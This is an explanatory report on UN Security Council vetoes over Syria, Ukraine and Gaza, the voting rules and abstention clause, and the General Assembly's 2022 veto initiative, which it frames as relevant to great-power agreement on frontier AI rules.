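# Security Council vetoes on Syria, Ukraine and Gaza, the 2022 General Assembly veto initiative, and great-power agreement on frontier AI

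## How does the veto work, and how often is it used?

The United Nations Charter gives the Security Council primary responsibility for international peace and security. The General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a seat, can discuss a war and recommend a response. The Council can also make decisions that bind every member, for instance by imposing sanctions. It has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States sit permanently (the permanent five, or P5), and the Assembly elects the other ten (the E10) for two-year terms. Any P5 member can veto a substantive decision by voting against it.

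Since 2011, Russia, China and the United States have repeatedly used the veto on resolutions about the wars in Syria, Ukraine and Gaza. The General Assembly responded in April 2022 by adopting Resolution 76/262, under which it debates each veto. The record is also relevant to whether the same governments could agree on rules for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time.

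### The voting rule

Under Article 27 of the Charter, a draft resolution on a matter of substance needs at least nine votes in favour, and it fails if a permanent member votes against it. An abstention by a permanent member does not block it. If a draft gets eight votes or fewer, it fails regardless, and a permanent member's vote against it is not counted as a veto. The UK government's *Vetoed Draft Resolutions in the United Nations Security Council 1946-2015* (2015) follows this convention and leaves out such votes. Until the Council was enlarged in 1965, the threshold was seven votes out of eleven.

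Two votes on 11 March 2026 show how this works. The United States and Israel had begun striking Iran on 28 February, and Iran had retaliated against Israel and Gulf states that host American forces. Bahrain, acting for the Gulf Cooperation Council and Jordan, proposed a text that condemned Iran's attacks on its neighbours and did not mention the American and Israeli strikes. Russia wrote a shorter one that named no country and urged all parties to stop fighting. China and Russia had called Bahrain's text unbalanced during the negotiations, but they abstained, and it passed as resolution 2817 by 13 votes to none. The Russian draft then got four votes in favour (China, Pakistan, Russia and Somalia), two against (Latvia and the United States) and nine abstentions, according to *The Middle East Crisis* (2026) by Security Council Report, a New York non-profit that follows the Council's work.

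The Russian draft received four of the nine votes it needed, so it would have failed even if the United States had abstained. The American vote was therefore not a veto. Dawn's *US vetoes Russian UNSC resolution on Iran war* (2026) calls it one, although it also lists only four votes in favour, and the Jewish Virtual Library's *UN Security Council Resolution Urging Halt to Middle East Hostilities* (2026) makes the same mistake. Mishra's *Security Council adopts Gulf-backed resolution condemning Iran attacks; Russia bid fails* (2026), written for the UN's own news service, correctly reports that the draft "failed to pass". The distinction matters because the General Assembly's 2022 procedure starts only after a veto.

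Something similar happened over Western Sahara on 30 October 2026. Russia vetoed an American draft that would have backed Moroccan sovereignty and ended the UN peacekeeping mission there. Russia's own draft, to extend the mission for a year, then got three votes in favour, one against and eleven abstentions, so the United States "didn't have to use its veto" (Lederer, 2026, *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*). Neither text was adopted, and the 35-year-old mission's mandate ran out the next day. When a mission or panel needs regular renewal, a single veto can close it.

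Procedural decisions, such as whether to hold a meeting, also need nine votes, but no permanent member can veto them, so China and Russia could not stop a Council discussion of Iran on 12 March 2026 (Reuters, *US and allies clash with Russia, China at UN over Iran*, 2026). Members have disagreed over which decisions are procedural. In May 1948, a proposal on Czechoslovakia would have set up a sub-committee to hear evidence. The Soviet Union voted against treating the proposal as procedural and then vetoed it, a move diplomats call the double veto.

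Another clause in Article 27(3) of the Charter would narrow the veto considerably if members obeyed it. Under this rule, known as obligatory abstention, a Council member that is party to a dispute must not vote on decisions about its peaceful settlement, though it may vote on coercive measures under Chapter VII. The United Kingdom complied in March 1947, when it abstained from a vote on its dispute with Albania over a minefield in the Corfu Channel. Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026), a study of the veto's history and attempts to restrain it, cites eight cases of compliance between 1946 and 1951, then sixteen breaches between 1952 and 1990. Compliance has been extremely rare since 1960. Lawyers disagree about what makes a state "party to a dispute", and drafts often don't make clear which chapter of the Charter they fall under, so a member that wants to vote can usually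 find an argument for doing so.

### Why the veto exists, and why it is likely to stay

The major powers would not found the UN without a veto. In its predecessor, the League of Nations, any member of the Council could block action, which led to gridlock, and the United States never joined. The founders of 1945 wanted to limit the power to block action to a few states and give those states a reason to stay. The major powers were also unwilling to enforce decisions they had opposed, perhaps with their own troops. The four governments that sponsored the UN's founding conference said they could not take on a duty to act "in consequence of a decision in which they had not concurred".

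The veto was also meant to lower the risk that a Council vote would lead to war between the major powers, by letting each of them block action against itself. On this view, a blocked resolution sometimes shows the system working as intended, although that is little comfort to people living through the war the resolution was about.

Smaller states objected to the veto at the founding conference in San Francisco. They argued that it broke the principle that states are sovereign equals, and that a fixed list of permanent members would become outdated as power shifted. Several also opposed extending the veto from enforcement to the peaceful settlement of disputes. They lost on every point. The American delegate Tom Connally told them they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but that they would also have torn up the Charter. He then tore up his copy of the draft in front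 of them.

Abolishing the veto would require an amendment under Article 108 of the UN Charter, which takes a two-thirds vote of the General Assembly and ratification by two-thirds of all member states, including all five permanent members. Any one of the five could therefore block it. An amendment in the 1960s enlarged the Council from eleven seats to fifteen, but it left the permanent members' veto intact. Security Council Report expects the veto to remain in its present form for the foreseeable future, which seems right.

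### How often the permanent members use it

The permanent members cast 320 vetoes on 264 draft resolutions and amendments from the UN's founding to the end of 2025, by Security Council Report's count. There are more vetoes than texts because two or three members sometimes veto the same text. The data come from SCProcedure's *Vetoes of draft resolutions and proposed amendments* (2025), a table on the website that updates a standard handbook of Council procedure by Loraine Sievers and Sam Daws.

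| Permanent member | Vetoes to end of 2025 | Without votes on UN membership | Latest veto to end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union/Russia | 155 | 104 | February 2025 |
| United States | 94 | 87 | September 2025 |
| United Kingdom | 30 | 30 | December 1989 |
| China | 21 | 19 | March 2024 |
| France | 18 | 18 | December 1989 |

The country totals add up to 318. The other two vetoes were cast in private meetings on the choice of a Secretary-General, in 1953 and 1996. The official communiqués did not name the countries responsible, although the Soviet Union and the United States later acknowledged the vetoes.

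Moscow's lead owes a lot to the early years. It had cast 75 of its 155 vetoes by the end of 1955, many of them against countries applying to join the UN; once SCProcedure sets membership votes aside, the gap between Russia and the United States shrinks to 17. The United States cast no veto until March 1970. Since then it has cast more than anyone else, most often to shield Israel. The People's Republic of China was sparing for decades and has become less so: 16 of its 20 vetoes up to 2025 date from 2007 or later, all of them cast together with Russia. (The remaining one in the table belongs to the Republic of China, which held the seat until 1971.)

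France and the United Kingdom last used the veto on 23 December 1989, when they joined the United States in blocking a condemnation of the American invasion of Panama. Both have voted against drafts since, including a September 2025 text that would have extended sanctions relief for Iran. That text received only four votes in favour, according to a United Nations press release, so by the rule above neither vote was a veto.

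Vetoes have become more frequent. Permanent members vetoed 30 drafts between 1990 and 2014, or 1.2 a year, and 37 between 2015 and 2024, or 3.7 a year. Syria accounts for a good part of the increase, with 4 of the earlier drafts and 14 of the later ones, but without it the rate still more than doubles, from about 1.0 to 2.3 a year. Permanent members vetoed seven drafts in 2024, the most in any year since 1986, and four in 2025. By the end of October 2026 they had vetoed at least three more that year: one on shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, one on the panel of experts that monitors sanctions on Iran, and the American draft on Western Sahara. Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) describes the veto on the Iran panel.

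The 1990s are an unusually low baseline, however, with ten vetoed drafts, the fewest of any decade in the UN's history. From 1946 to 1989 the average was about 4.4 a year, so veto use has risen back towards its Cold War rate but has not yet exceeded it.

Some of the rise also comes from the sponsors of drafts. Sievers and Daws (2022), in *Vetoes, insufficient votes and competing drafts reveal an increasingly divided Security Council*, a page they updated in January 2025, argue that members increasingly force votes they know they will lose, to publicly expose the other side's position. Their best evidence is the rise in drafts that failed for lack of votes, without a veto, from 5 between 1990 and 2009 to 26 between 2010 and the update. In June 2018 the United States was the only member to vote for its own draft on the Palestinian question. If governments have grown this willing to lose in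 public, then part of the increase in vetoes reflects disagreements that an earlier Council would have kept private.

### The hidden veto

The counts also understate how often the veto is used, probably by more than they overstate it, because they omit hidden vetoes. A hidden veto (or "pocket veto") is a threat of veto that weakens a draft or keeps it from being put to a vote. Security Council Report names Rwanda, Sri Lanka and Sudan among the places where explicit or implicit threats prevented meaningful action against atrocities. NATO intervened in Kosovo in 1999 without Council authorisation because its members expected a Russian veto and possibly a Chinese one. The Rwanda and Kosovo cases both date from the 1990s, the decade with the fewest vetoed drafts, so a low count is poor evidence that the permanent members agreed.

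A draft can be weakened to avoid a veto and still be vetoed. Bahrain's draft on reopening the Strait of Hormuz, prepared with American support, originally authorised the use of force, as the Gulf states wanted. The version put to a vote on 7 April 2026 no longer did, presumably to avoid Russian and Chinese vetoes. Russia and China vetoed it anyway, with 11 votes in favour, two against and two abstentions (Agence France-Presse, 2026). The tables will show the veto but not the earlier concession.

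Permanent members can hold up a candidate without casting a formal veto, as two have done in the current search for the next Secretary-General. The Council recommends a candidate to the Assembly, and any permanent member can veto the recommendation. To avoid a veto, members first hold informal closed-door polls, marking each name "encouraged", "discouraged" or "no opinion expressed". Some rounds use coloured ballots to distinguish the permanent members' votes, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 9th straw poll for next secretary-general* (2026). After the October round with such ballots, ABC News' *Latest vote shows no candidate for UN chief has the required support* (2026) reported that none of the seven candidates had the backing of all five permanent members. In the tenth poll, on 30 November, the front-runner, Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, had 11 favourable votes, two more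 than she needs. But two of the four votes against her came from permanent members, according to leaked results in Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026).

Nobody knows how common veto threats are. Written records normally exist only for drafts that a sponsor circulates as Council documents, and sponsors seldom do that without some hope of success. An implied threat is also easy to deny afterwards. Security Council Report suggests that a think tank or university keep a register of threats, noting who made each one, how, and what the draft contained. Russia has argued that the veto should push Council members to compromise. It may sometimes do so, and a weakened resolution can be better than none, but the Hormuz draft shows that concessions do not always get a resolution adopted.

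### Taking a matter to the General Assembly

When disagreement among the permanent five keeps the Council from acting on a threat to peace, the Assembly can take up the matter under the Uniting for Peace procedure, though it is a weaker body. The Assembly created the procedure in November 1950, during the Korean War. Nine Council members can refer a matter to the Assembly, and no one can veto the referral because the vote is procedural. A majority of the Assembly can also start the process. If the Assembly is not sitting, it can meet within 24 hours in an emergency special session, which it can suspend and resume for years. The tenth such session, on the occupied Palestinian territory, opened in 1997 and has resumed several times since October 2023. In February 2022, the Council made its first referral in forty years, which led to the eleventh session, on Ukraine.

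The Assembly's resolutions in these sessions are recommendations, and they need a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. The Assembly can recommend collective measures, including the use of force in some circumstances, but it cannot order any state to take part. The lawyer Larry D. Johnson has questioned whether the procedure still serves much purpose, since the Assembly now meets throughout the year and takes up conflicts that are before the Council.

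## What was blocked on Syria, Ukraine and Gaza, and what still passed?

### Syria: Libya, sanctions and aid

Russia has vetoed 18 drafts on Syria since the war began in 2011, and China joined it on ten of them, by Security Council Report's count. The first veto came on 4 October 2011, about seven months into President Bashar al-Assad's crackdown on protesters. It blocked a draft in which France, Germany, Portugal and the United Kingdom asked the Council to condemn the crackdown, demand that it stop, and consider non-military measures such as sanctions after 30 days. Nine members voted in favour, Russia and China voted against, and Brazil, India, Lebanon and South Africa abstained.

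Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, justified the veto by pointing to Libya. In March 2011 Russia and China had abstained on a resolution that authorised force to protect Libyan civilians, and NATO's air campaign then helped rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. Churkin feared that NATO would treat Libya as a model, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Draft Resolution Condemning Syria's Crackdown* (2011). China objected to interference in Syria's internal affairs and said sanctions could make things worse. The sponsors replied that they had taken immediate sanctions out of the text and ruled out military measures under it. The American ambassador, Susan Rice, called the Libya argument a ruse by governments that would rather sell arms to Assad.

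South Africa shared Russia's worry about Libya. It had voted for the Libya resolution, but it abstained on Syria partly because the sponsors had refused to add language opposing military intervention. This makes Russia's argument harder to dismiss as a pretext in 2011, but the argument is much less convincing as a reason for Russia's later votes against aid convoys and chemical weapons inspectors.

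Russia and China vetoed two more drafts in 2012. The other 13 members voted for the February draft, which backed the Arab League's peace plan, according to the UN's *Security Council Fails to Adopt Draft Resolution on Syria*. The July draft threatened sanctions if Assad did not pull heavy weapons out of towns. Eleven members voted for it, and Pakistan and South Africa abstained. In May 2014 Russia and China vetoed a French proposal to refer Syria to the International Criminal Court, again with 13 votes in favour. Other vetoes blocked demands for ceasefires in Aleppo in 2016 and Idlib in 2019.

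Five vetoes concerned humanitarian aid. In July 2014 the Council had unanimously allowed UN convoys to reach opposition-held areas through four border crossings without the Syrian government's consent. This permission had to be renewed regularly, and Russia used the renewals to narrow it. Russia and China vetoed a renewal in December 2019, after which the Council kept two crossings open. They vetoed two more drafts in July 2020, and the Council then kept only one crossing open, Bab al-Hawa on the Turkish border. In July 2022 Russia alone vetoed a one-year renewal, with 13 members in favour and China abstaining. Four days later the Council approved a six-month renewal, the term Russia had wanted.

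Russia argued that the crossings infringed Syria's sovereignty and that aid should go through Damascus. Western governments answered that Assad had withheld aid from his opponents, and that millions of people in the north-west depended on the convoys. In July 2023 Russia vetoed a nine-month renewal, and the Council's authorisation lapsed. Assad's government then let the UN use Bab al-Hawa, so aid resumed that September, but Damascus could now withdraw its permission.

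### The chemical weapons deal and its investigators

The most ambitious agreement on Syria, to remove its chemical weapons, began with a remark at a press conference. On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. President Barack Obama planned military strikes, then decided to ask Congress for approval, which he looked unlikely to get. On 9 September a reporter asked the American secretary of state, John Kerry, whether Assad could do anything to avoid an attack. Kerry said Assad could hand over all his chemical weapons within a week, but wasn't about to. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, responded immediately, and five days later he and Kerry had a framework agreement. *Plan Set to Rid Syria of Chemical Arms*, Horner's article in *Arms Control Today*, gives a detailed account.

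The agreement gave Syria a week to list its chemical weapons and set mid-2014 as the deadline for eliminating them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the global ban, would inspect the sites. On 27 September the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2118, its first on Syria in 17 months. In it, the Council required Syria to give inspectors unrestricted access and said it would impose measures under Chapter VII if Syria did not comply.

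Russia and the United States disagreed about that last promise from the first evening. Kerry said non-compliance would lead to Chapter VII action. Lavrov said that the resolution did not allow coercive measures and that violations must be "100 per cent proven", according to the United Nations' *Security Council Requires Scheduled Destruction of Syria's Chemical Weapons* (2013). In practice, any penalty needed a further resolution, which Russia could veto. In February 2017, Russia and China vetoed sanctions that Western members had proposed over chemical attacks.

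The deal still removed a large chemical arsenal. By June 2014 Syria had shipped out its declared stockpile of about 1,300 tonnes, with Russian and Chinese warships helping to escort it. Specialists destroyed much of it aboard an American ship and the rest in several countries. In September 2013 a Russian official had told Horner that Moscow had considered and rejected removal, so Moscow and Washington kept solving practical problems after signing the deal.

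However, Syria had not declared all its chemical weapons. Horner mentioned reports of gaps in its first list, and the government that replaced Assad in December 2024 has been finding weapons he kept. It is working with inspectors to destroy them, according to Hammoud (2026) in *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability*, an article for the Syrian state news agency. Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reports that the OPCW has confirmed the destruction of at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such effort since 2014.

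Chemical attacks continued after the 2013 deal, and for two years the UN had no body to determine who was responsible. The UN team that examined Ghouta could say only whether someone had used chemical weapons. In August 2015 the Council unanimously created the Joint Investigative Mechanism, run by the UN and the OPCW, to identify the perpetrators. In 2016 the mechanism blamed Syrian government forces for three chlorine attacks and the Islamic State group for a mustard gas attack. Russia disputed the findings against the Syrian government, its ally, but agreed to renew the mechanism's mandate that November.

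The UN probe's next big case was Khan Shaykhun, an opposition-held town where a sarin attack on 4 April 2017 killed at least 87 people, 30 of them children, according to DW's *Russia vetoes extension of UN Syria probe* (2017). On 24 October, two days before the probe's report was due, the United States asked the Council to extend its mandate for a year. Russia wanted to postpone the vote until members had read the report. It lost a procedural vote on postponement by four to eight, then vetoed the extension. Eleven members voted for the extension, Bolivia joined Russia in voting against, and China and Kazakhstan abstained.

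Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, said the Americans had staged the vote to embarrass his country, and that Russia would accept clear evidence of guilt. Bolivia and China also wanted more time for consultation. The British ambassador answered that making the mandate depend on the findings was itself political, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism*. Uruguay worried about a delay because, after a late renewal in 2016, experienced staff had left and the mechanism had stopped work for months.

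The report held the Syrian government responsible for the attack at Khan Shaykhun and the Islamic State group responsible for a mustard gas attack at Umm Hawsh. Russia rejected the first finding and demanded major reforms. On 16 November it vetoed an American proposal to extend the mechanism, which had 11 votes in favour. A Russian-backed alternative got only four. The next day Japan proposed a 30-day extension to allow more talks, and Russia vetoed that too. The mechanism then had to shut down (Sanders-Zakre, *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe*).

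Some of Russia's criticisms were reasonable. Egypt, which voted for the October extension, also wanted investigators to visit attack sites and improve their methods. But if Russia had mainly wanted reform, it could have accepted 30 days to negotiate it. Russia also vetoed a replacement body in April 2018. That June, the OPCW's member states, who have no veto there, voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation assign blame itself. It later held Syria's air force responsible for several attacks.

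### Ukraine

Russia vetoed two drafts on Ukraine before its full-scale invasion. In March 2014 it blocked a draft declaring that the planned referendum in Crimea had no validity. Thirteen members voted for the draft and China abstained. In July 2015 Russia blocked a tribunal to prosecute those responsible for shooting down a Malaysian airliner over eastern Ukraine.

On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States and Albania put forward a draft resolution deploring Russia's aggression and demanding that it withdraw. To win China's abstention, the sponsors had changed "condemns" to "deplores" and dropped a reference to Chapter VII of the UN Charter. Eleven members voted in favour, China, India and the United Arab Emirates abstained, and Russia vetoed it. Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, called the draft anti-Russian and said it ignored the people of the Donbas,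 in eastern Ukraine, whom Russia claimed to be defending.

On 30 September 2022 Russia vetoed a draft resolution condemning the referendums it had organised in four occupied regions of Ukraine. Ten members voted for it, and Brazil, China, Gabon and India abstained. Nebenzia, Russia's ambassador, asked whether the sponsors seriously expected Russia to support such a text, and accused them of provoking a veto so that they could complain about it. He was right that the result was foregone, but his reasoning implies that no permanent member should ever have to vote on its own conduct.

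The Council then adopted no resolution on the war until 24 February 2025, the third anniversary of the invasion. The United States, with Donald Trump back in office, proposed a very short text that called for a swift end to the conflict without naming Russia as the aggressor. European members proposed amendments, and Russia vetoed one that reaffirmed Ukraine's sovereignty and territorial integrity and another that called for a just and lasting peace in line with the Charter. The text passed as Resolution 2774 by ten votes to none, with Russia, China and the United States in favour. France and the United Kingdom, which could have vetoed it, abstained along with Denmark, Greece and Slovenia.

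### Was Russia allowed to vote?

Several lawyers argue that Russia was barred from these votes by Article 27(3) of the Charter, which requires a party to a dispute to abstain. Russia seems clearly to be a party to its dispute with Ukraine. The rule does not apply to coercive measures, but the February 2022 draft contained no sanctions and did not authorise force. The sponsors had also removed the reference to Chapter VII, which strengthened, perhaps unintentionally, the case that the rule applied.

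The legal scholar Akira Kato, whose work Security Council Report cites, argues that the rule has not lapsed even though members have long ignored it, because states have not tacitly agreed to end it and many still invoke it. Norway said after the February veto that Russia should have abstained "in the spirit of the Charter", and Ecuador and Sierra Leone made similar complaints in later Council meetings. In September 2024 the General Assembly adopted the Pact for the Future, a broad statement on international cooperation, which calls on states to follow Article 27(3).

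The Charter distinguishes a "dispute" from a "situation", and the abstention rule mentions only disputes. Some lawyers therefore think a state can vote when the Council is dealing with a situation. Kato replies that a dispute and a situation can exist at the same time, so the label on the agenda doesn't determine whether the rule applies. That seems the better reading, since otherwise a country could avoid the rule through careful wording.

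The exemption for coercive measures is a bigger problem. Russia could argue that a text accusing it of aggression belongs under Chapter VII, which deals with acts of aggression, even if the text imposes no penalty. The lawyer Larry D. Johnson has suggested that sponsors explicitly cite Chapter VI, on peaceful settlement, in their drafts. The Assembly could also ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, although it could not control the answer.

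The other permanent members have had little reason to insist on the rule. In March 2014 no Council member raised it when explaining its vote on Crimea, and Security Council Report suggests that the other four may have feared challenges to their own votes. In a November 2025 debate, nine speakers called for Council members to obey the rule, all of them from outside the Council.

If Russia had abstained, the February 2022 draft would have passed with 11 votes. The resolution probably wouldn't have stopped the invasion, because Chapter VI resolutions generally recommend action rather than compel it. The two European amendments of 2025 would also have passed. The rule would do less to prevent vetoes cast for an ally. It would not normally stop the United States from voting on Israel's wars, and it would have stopped Russia from voting on Syria only if Russia counted as a party to that conflict,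 which is at least arguable after its air force joined in 2015.

### Israel and Gaza

The United States vetoed three drafts on Israel and the Palestinians between 2011 and 2018. In February 2011 it cast the only vote against a draft condemning Israeli settlements. It said it agreed that the settlements were illegitimate, but it thought the resolution would harden both sides' positions. In December 2017 it alone opposed a draft that would have rejected Trump's recognition of Jerusalem as Israel's capital. In June 2018 it vetoed a draft calling for the protection of Palestinian civilians after Israeli troops shot protesters at the Gaza border. The draft had ten votes in favour, and the United States objected that it did not mention Hamas, the armed group that ruled Gaza.

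Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, and Israel went to war in Gaza. The United States cast eight more vetoes by September 2025, seven on the war and one on Palestinian membership of the UN, according to the list in United Nations University's *The Veto Initiative* (2024). Russia and China vetoed two American drafts. The table lists all ten vetoed drafts alongside the main resolutions that passed.

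| Date | Proposal | For–against–abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 Oct 2023 | Brazil: humanitarian pauses | 12–1–2 | US veto |
| 25 Oct 2023 | United States: pauses, and Israel's right to defend itself | 10–3–2 | Russian and Chinese veto |
| 15 Nov 2023 | Malta: longer humanitarian pauses | 12–0–3 | Resolution 2712 |
| 8 Dec 2023 | United Arab Emirates: humanitarian ceasefire | 13–1–1 | US veto |
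| 22 Dec 2023 | Russia: amendment calling for a suspension of hostilities | 10–1–4 | US veto |
| 22 Dec 2023 | United Arab Emirates: more aid | 13–0–2 | Resolution 2720 |
| 20 Feb 2024 | Algeria: humanitarian ceasefire | 13–1–1 | US veto |
| 22 Mar 2024 | United States: ceasefire linked to hostage talks | 11–3–1 | Russian and Chinese veto |
| 25 Mar 2024 | Elected members: ceasefire for Ramadan | 14–0–1 | Resolution 2728 |
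| 18 Apr 2024 | Algeria: Palestinian membership of the UN | 12–1–2 | US veto |
| 10 Jun 2024 | United States: three-phase ceasefire plan | 14–0–1 | Resolution 2735 |
| 20 Nov 2024 | Elected members: unconditional ceasefire | 14–1–0 | US veto |
| 4 Jun 2025 | Elected members: ceasefire and unrestricted aid | 14–1–0 | US veto |
| 18 Sep 2025 | Elected members: ceasefire and unrestricted aid | 14–1–0 | US veto |
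| 17 Nov 2025 | United States: Trump's peace plan for Gaza | 13–0–2 | Resolution 2803 |

The United States' reasons for its vetoes changed over time. In October 2023 it objected that Brazil's draft left out Israel's right to defend itself, and in February 2024 it said that Algeria's would endanger talks on freeing hostages. On Palestinian membership, it argued that statehood should come from negotiations with Israel. In November 2024 the elected members' draft demanded both a ceasefire and the release of all hostages. The United States rejected it mainly because the ceasefire did not depend on the release, as UN Geneva's *United States vetoes Gaza ceasefire resolution at Security Council* reports.

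In June 2025 the American representative said more bluntly that "any product that undermines our close ally Israel's security is a non-starter." She said a permanent ceasefire would leave Hamas able to attack again, and accused the sponsors of seeking a veto for show. Slovenia, which introduced the draft, denied this and said its aim was purely humanitarian (United Nations, *Security Council fails to adopt resolution calling for permanent ceasefire in Gaza*, 2025). By the September vote there was famine in Gaza. Algeria's ambassador asked the Palestinians to forgive the Council for failing to save their children (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution on Gaza Ceasefire*, 2025).

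Russia and China said the American draft of October 2023 should have called for a ceasefire. They called the March 2024 draft too vague because it referred to the "imperative" of a ceasefire without demanding one. Three days later the Council adopted the elected members' Resolution 2728, which demanded a ceasefire for the rest of Ramadan. The United States abstained, American officials then described the resolution as non-binding, and the fighting continued. This is some evidence that the vetoed ceasefire demands would not have ended the war on their own either. The truces of January and October 2025 came from mediation by the United States, Qatar and Egypt. Nobody can know whether earlier Council demands would have brought a truce sooner.

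In Resolution 2803, the Council endorsed Trump's plan, authorised an international stabilisation force for Gaza, and welcomed a Board of Peace, chaired by Trump, to oversee the territory's administration until the end of 2027. Russia had circulated a rival draft and disliked how little control the Council would have, but it abstained, as did China. Russia said it had taken account of the Palestinian Authority's and Arab states' support for the plan.

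### Do vetoes simply protect the vetoing state or its allies?

This explanation covers most of the vetoes on the three wars. Russia used its vetoes to protect itself over Ukraine and to protect Assad in Syria, where it had a naval base. The United States used its vetoes to protect Israel. The same explanation can also apply to some agreements. By supporting Resolution 2118, Russia agreed to the removal of Assad's chemical weapons but helped spare him an American attack.

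That explanation fits China less well, since China had no comparable stake in Assad. China joined Russia in vetoing sanctions and a referral to the International Criminal Court, but abstained on all four drafts to extend or replace the chemical weapons investigation. China's stated opposition to coercion and outside interference fits those votes better than loyalty to Assad does, but it does not explain why China vetoed cross-border aid in 2019 and 2020 and only abstained in 2022 and 2023.

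Russia and China vetoed the American drafts on Gaza, though they weren't shielding an ally. They were more likely motivated by rivalry with Washington and a wish to side with Arab governments. The United Arab Emirates voted against the first draft and Algeria against the second.

Alliances are also a poor guide to when a permanent member will use its veto. The United States vetoed a resolution condemning Israeli settlements in 2011, but let a similar one pass in December 2016 by abstaining. Israel was its ally both times, but by the second vote Obama was about to leave office and had lost patience with Israel's government.

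Allies can also change. On 6 November 2025 the Council voted 14 to none to lift sanctions on Syria's new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, a former al-Qaeda commander whose forces had overthrown Assad eleven months earlier. Russia voted yes, probably because it hoped to keep its bases in Syria, and China abstained over concerns about foreign fighters there. If "ally" means any government that a permanent member currently wants to please, the theory can fit almost every vote but is little help in predicting one.

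Regional support may also matter, as Russia's explanation of its abstention on Resolution 2803 suggests, but it was not enough in February 2012, when Russia and China vetoed a text backing the Arab League's plan for Syria. One difference is that Russia risked losing a friendly government in Damascus, while it had much less at stake in Gaza.

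## What does the 2022 veto initiative require, and has it changed anything?

Two months after Russia vetoed the draft resolution deploring its invasion of Ukraine, the General Assembly decided to debate every future veto. It adopted Resolution 76/262, known as the veto initiative, without a vote on 26 April 2022. The debates have taken place as planned, but vetoes have not become rarer, and by the end of August 2026 no debate had led to an Assembly resolution.

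### What the resolution requires

The UN General Assembly's *Standing mandate for a General Assembly debate when a veto is cast* (2022) requires the Assembly's president to convene a formal meeting within ten working days of any veto, so that members can debate the situation the vetoed draft was about. No state has to ask for the meeting. The requirement applies unless the Assembly is already meeting on the same situation in an emergency special session, usually under the Uniting for Peace procedure.

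The Assembly also invites the Council to send it a special report on the veto at least 72 hours before the debate. The Council seems to have done so. Denmark's ambassador said in April 2023 that the Council had reported after each veto, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Holds First-Ever Debate on Historic Veto Resolution*. The United Nations' *General Assembly* transcript page for the April 2026 debate on the Strait of Hormuz lists another special report.

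The permanent member that cast the veto may speak first, but it does not have to explain itself or speak at all. Many people believe that it must explain itself, and Kuwait's delegate told the Assembly in April 2023 that it must. Security Council Report found that every permanent member to cast a veto had chosen to speak, and China and Russia did so again in the autumn of 2026.

A debate doesn't have to end in a vote, though members can propose a resolution. A hidden veto doesn't trigger a debate.

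### Where the idea came from

In May 2012, Costa Rica, Jordan, Liechtenstein, Singapore and Switzerland proposed a more ambitious Assembly resolution. It asked the permanent members to explain each veto in a document for all UN members, and to stop vetoing action against genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. The UN's chief lawyer, Patricia O'Brien, advised that the draft would need a two-thirds majority. The permanent members strongly opposed it, and some other states feared it would distract from efforts to change the Council's structure. The five sponsors withdrew it.

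In 2015, France and Mexico proposed that the permanent members voluntarily and collectively agree not to use the veto in cases of mass atrocity. French foreign ministry planners had first worked on the idea in 1999, after NATO's intervention in Kosovo. By March 2026, 107 states supported the proposal, but France was still the only permanent member to do so.

The Accountability, Coherence and Transparency Group (ACT), which now has 27 member states, wrote a code of conduct the same year. Governments that join the code promise not to vote against a "credible" Council draft to prevent or end atrocities. The promise also covers elected members, since any state may one day sit on the Council. The United Kingdom required the word "credible", perhaps to guard against politically motivated drafts. The code is supported by 130 member states, including France and the United Kingdom.

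These pledges change little for France and the United Kingdom, since neither uses its veto any more. China, Russia and the United States have not joined either one.

Liechtenstein began work on the veto initiative before the pandemic, which interrupted it. Russia's February 2022 veto gave the idea new momentum. Unlike the pledges, the initiative applies to every veto, whatever the subject, and commits the Assembly to do something. It also requires very little of the permanent members, which probably explains why it succeeded where the 2012 draft failed.

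### Why three permanent members backed it

France, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the 83 co-sponsors. France joined shortly before the meeting, after the other 26 members of the European Union had done so. Supporting the text was an indirect way to criticise Russia, as Security Council Report points out. Like the pledges, it required little of France and the United Kingdom.

The United States may have expected the initiative to add few debates on its own vetoes, because it mostly uses them on resolutions about Israel, which the Assembly was already discussing in its tenth emergency special session. Of the eight vetoes the United States has cast since the initiative, the Assembly took up four in the emergency session but still debated the other four under the new procedure.

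Russia told the Assembly that the real problem was some Council members' refusal to compromise. It said permanent members already explained their vetoes in public, so repeating the explanation would add nothing, and it objected to what it saw as an attempt to pressure the Council. China preferred emergency sessions and warned that the new mandate would probably cause "procedural confusion and inconsistency", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution*.

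Some states outside the permanent five were also unhappy. Brazil and the Philippines said they would have abstained in a vote. Indonesia complained that the sponsors had offered the text on a "take-it-or-leave-it" basis, and Belarus said the sponsors had held only one exchange of views, a week before the adoption. France sponsored the text but said that the Assembly could not become a judge of the Council.

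### What the debates have produced

Permanent members used the veto on 20 occasions between May 2022 and the end of August 2026, according to United Nations University. The Assembly held 14 debates under Resolution 76/262 and dealt with the other six cases in emergency sessions. Four of the debates were about Gaza, and others were about aid to Syria, sanctions on Mali and North Korea, the war in Sudan and weapons in space. The Assembly adopted no resolution in any of the 14 debates.

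China's warning about inconsistency was partly right. The Assembly took up five of the vetoes on Gaza in emergency sessions and the other four in ordinary debates. It also used an emergency session for Russia's 2022 veto on the referendums in Ukraine, but an ordinary debate for the two amendments Russia vetoed in 2025. The difference matters because the Assembly has adopted resolutions in some of the emergency sessions.

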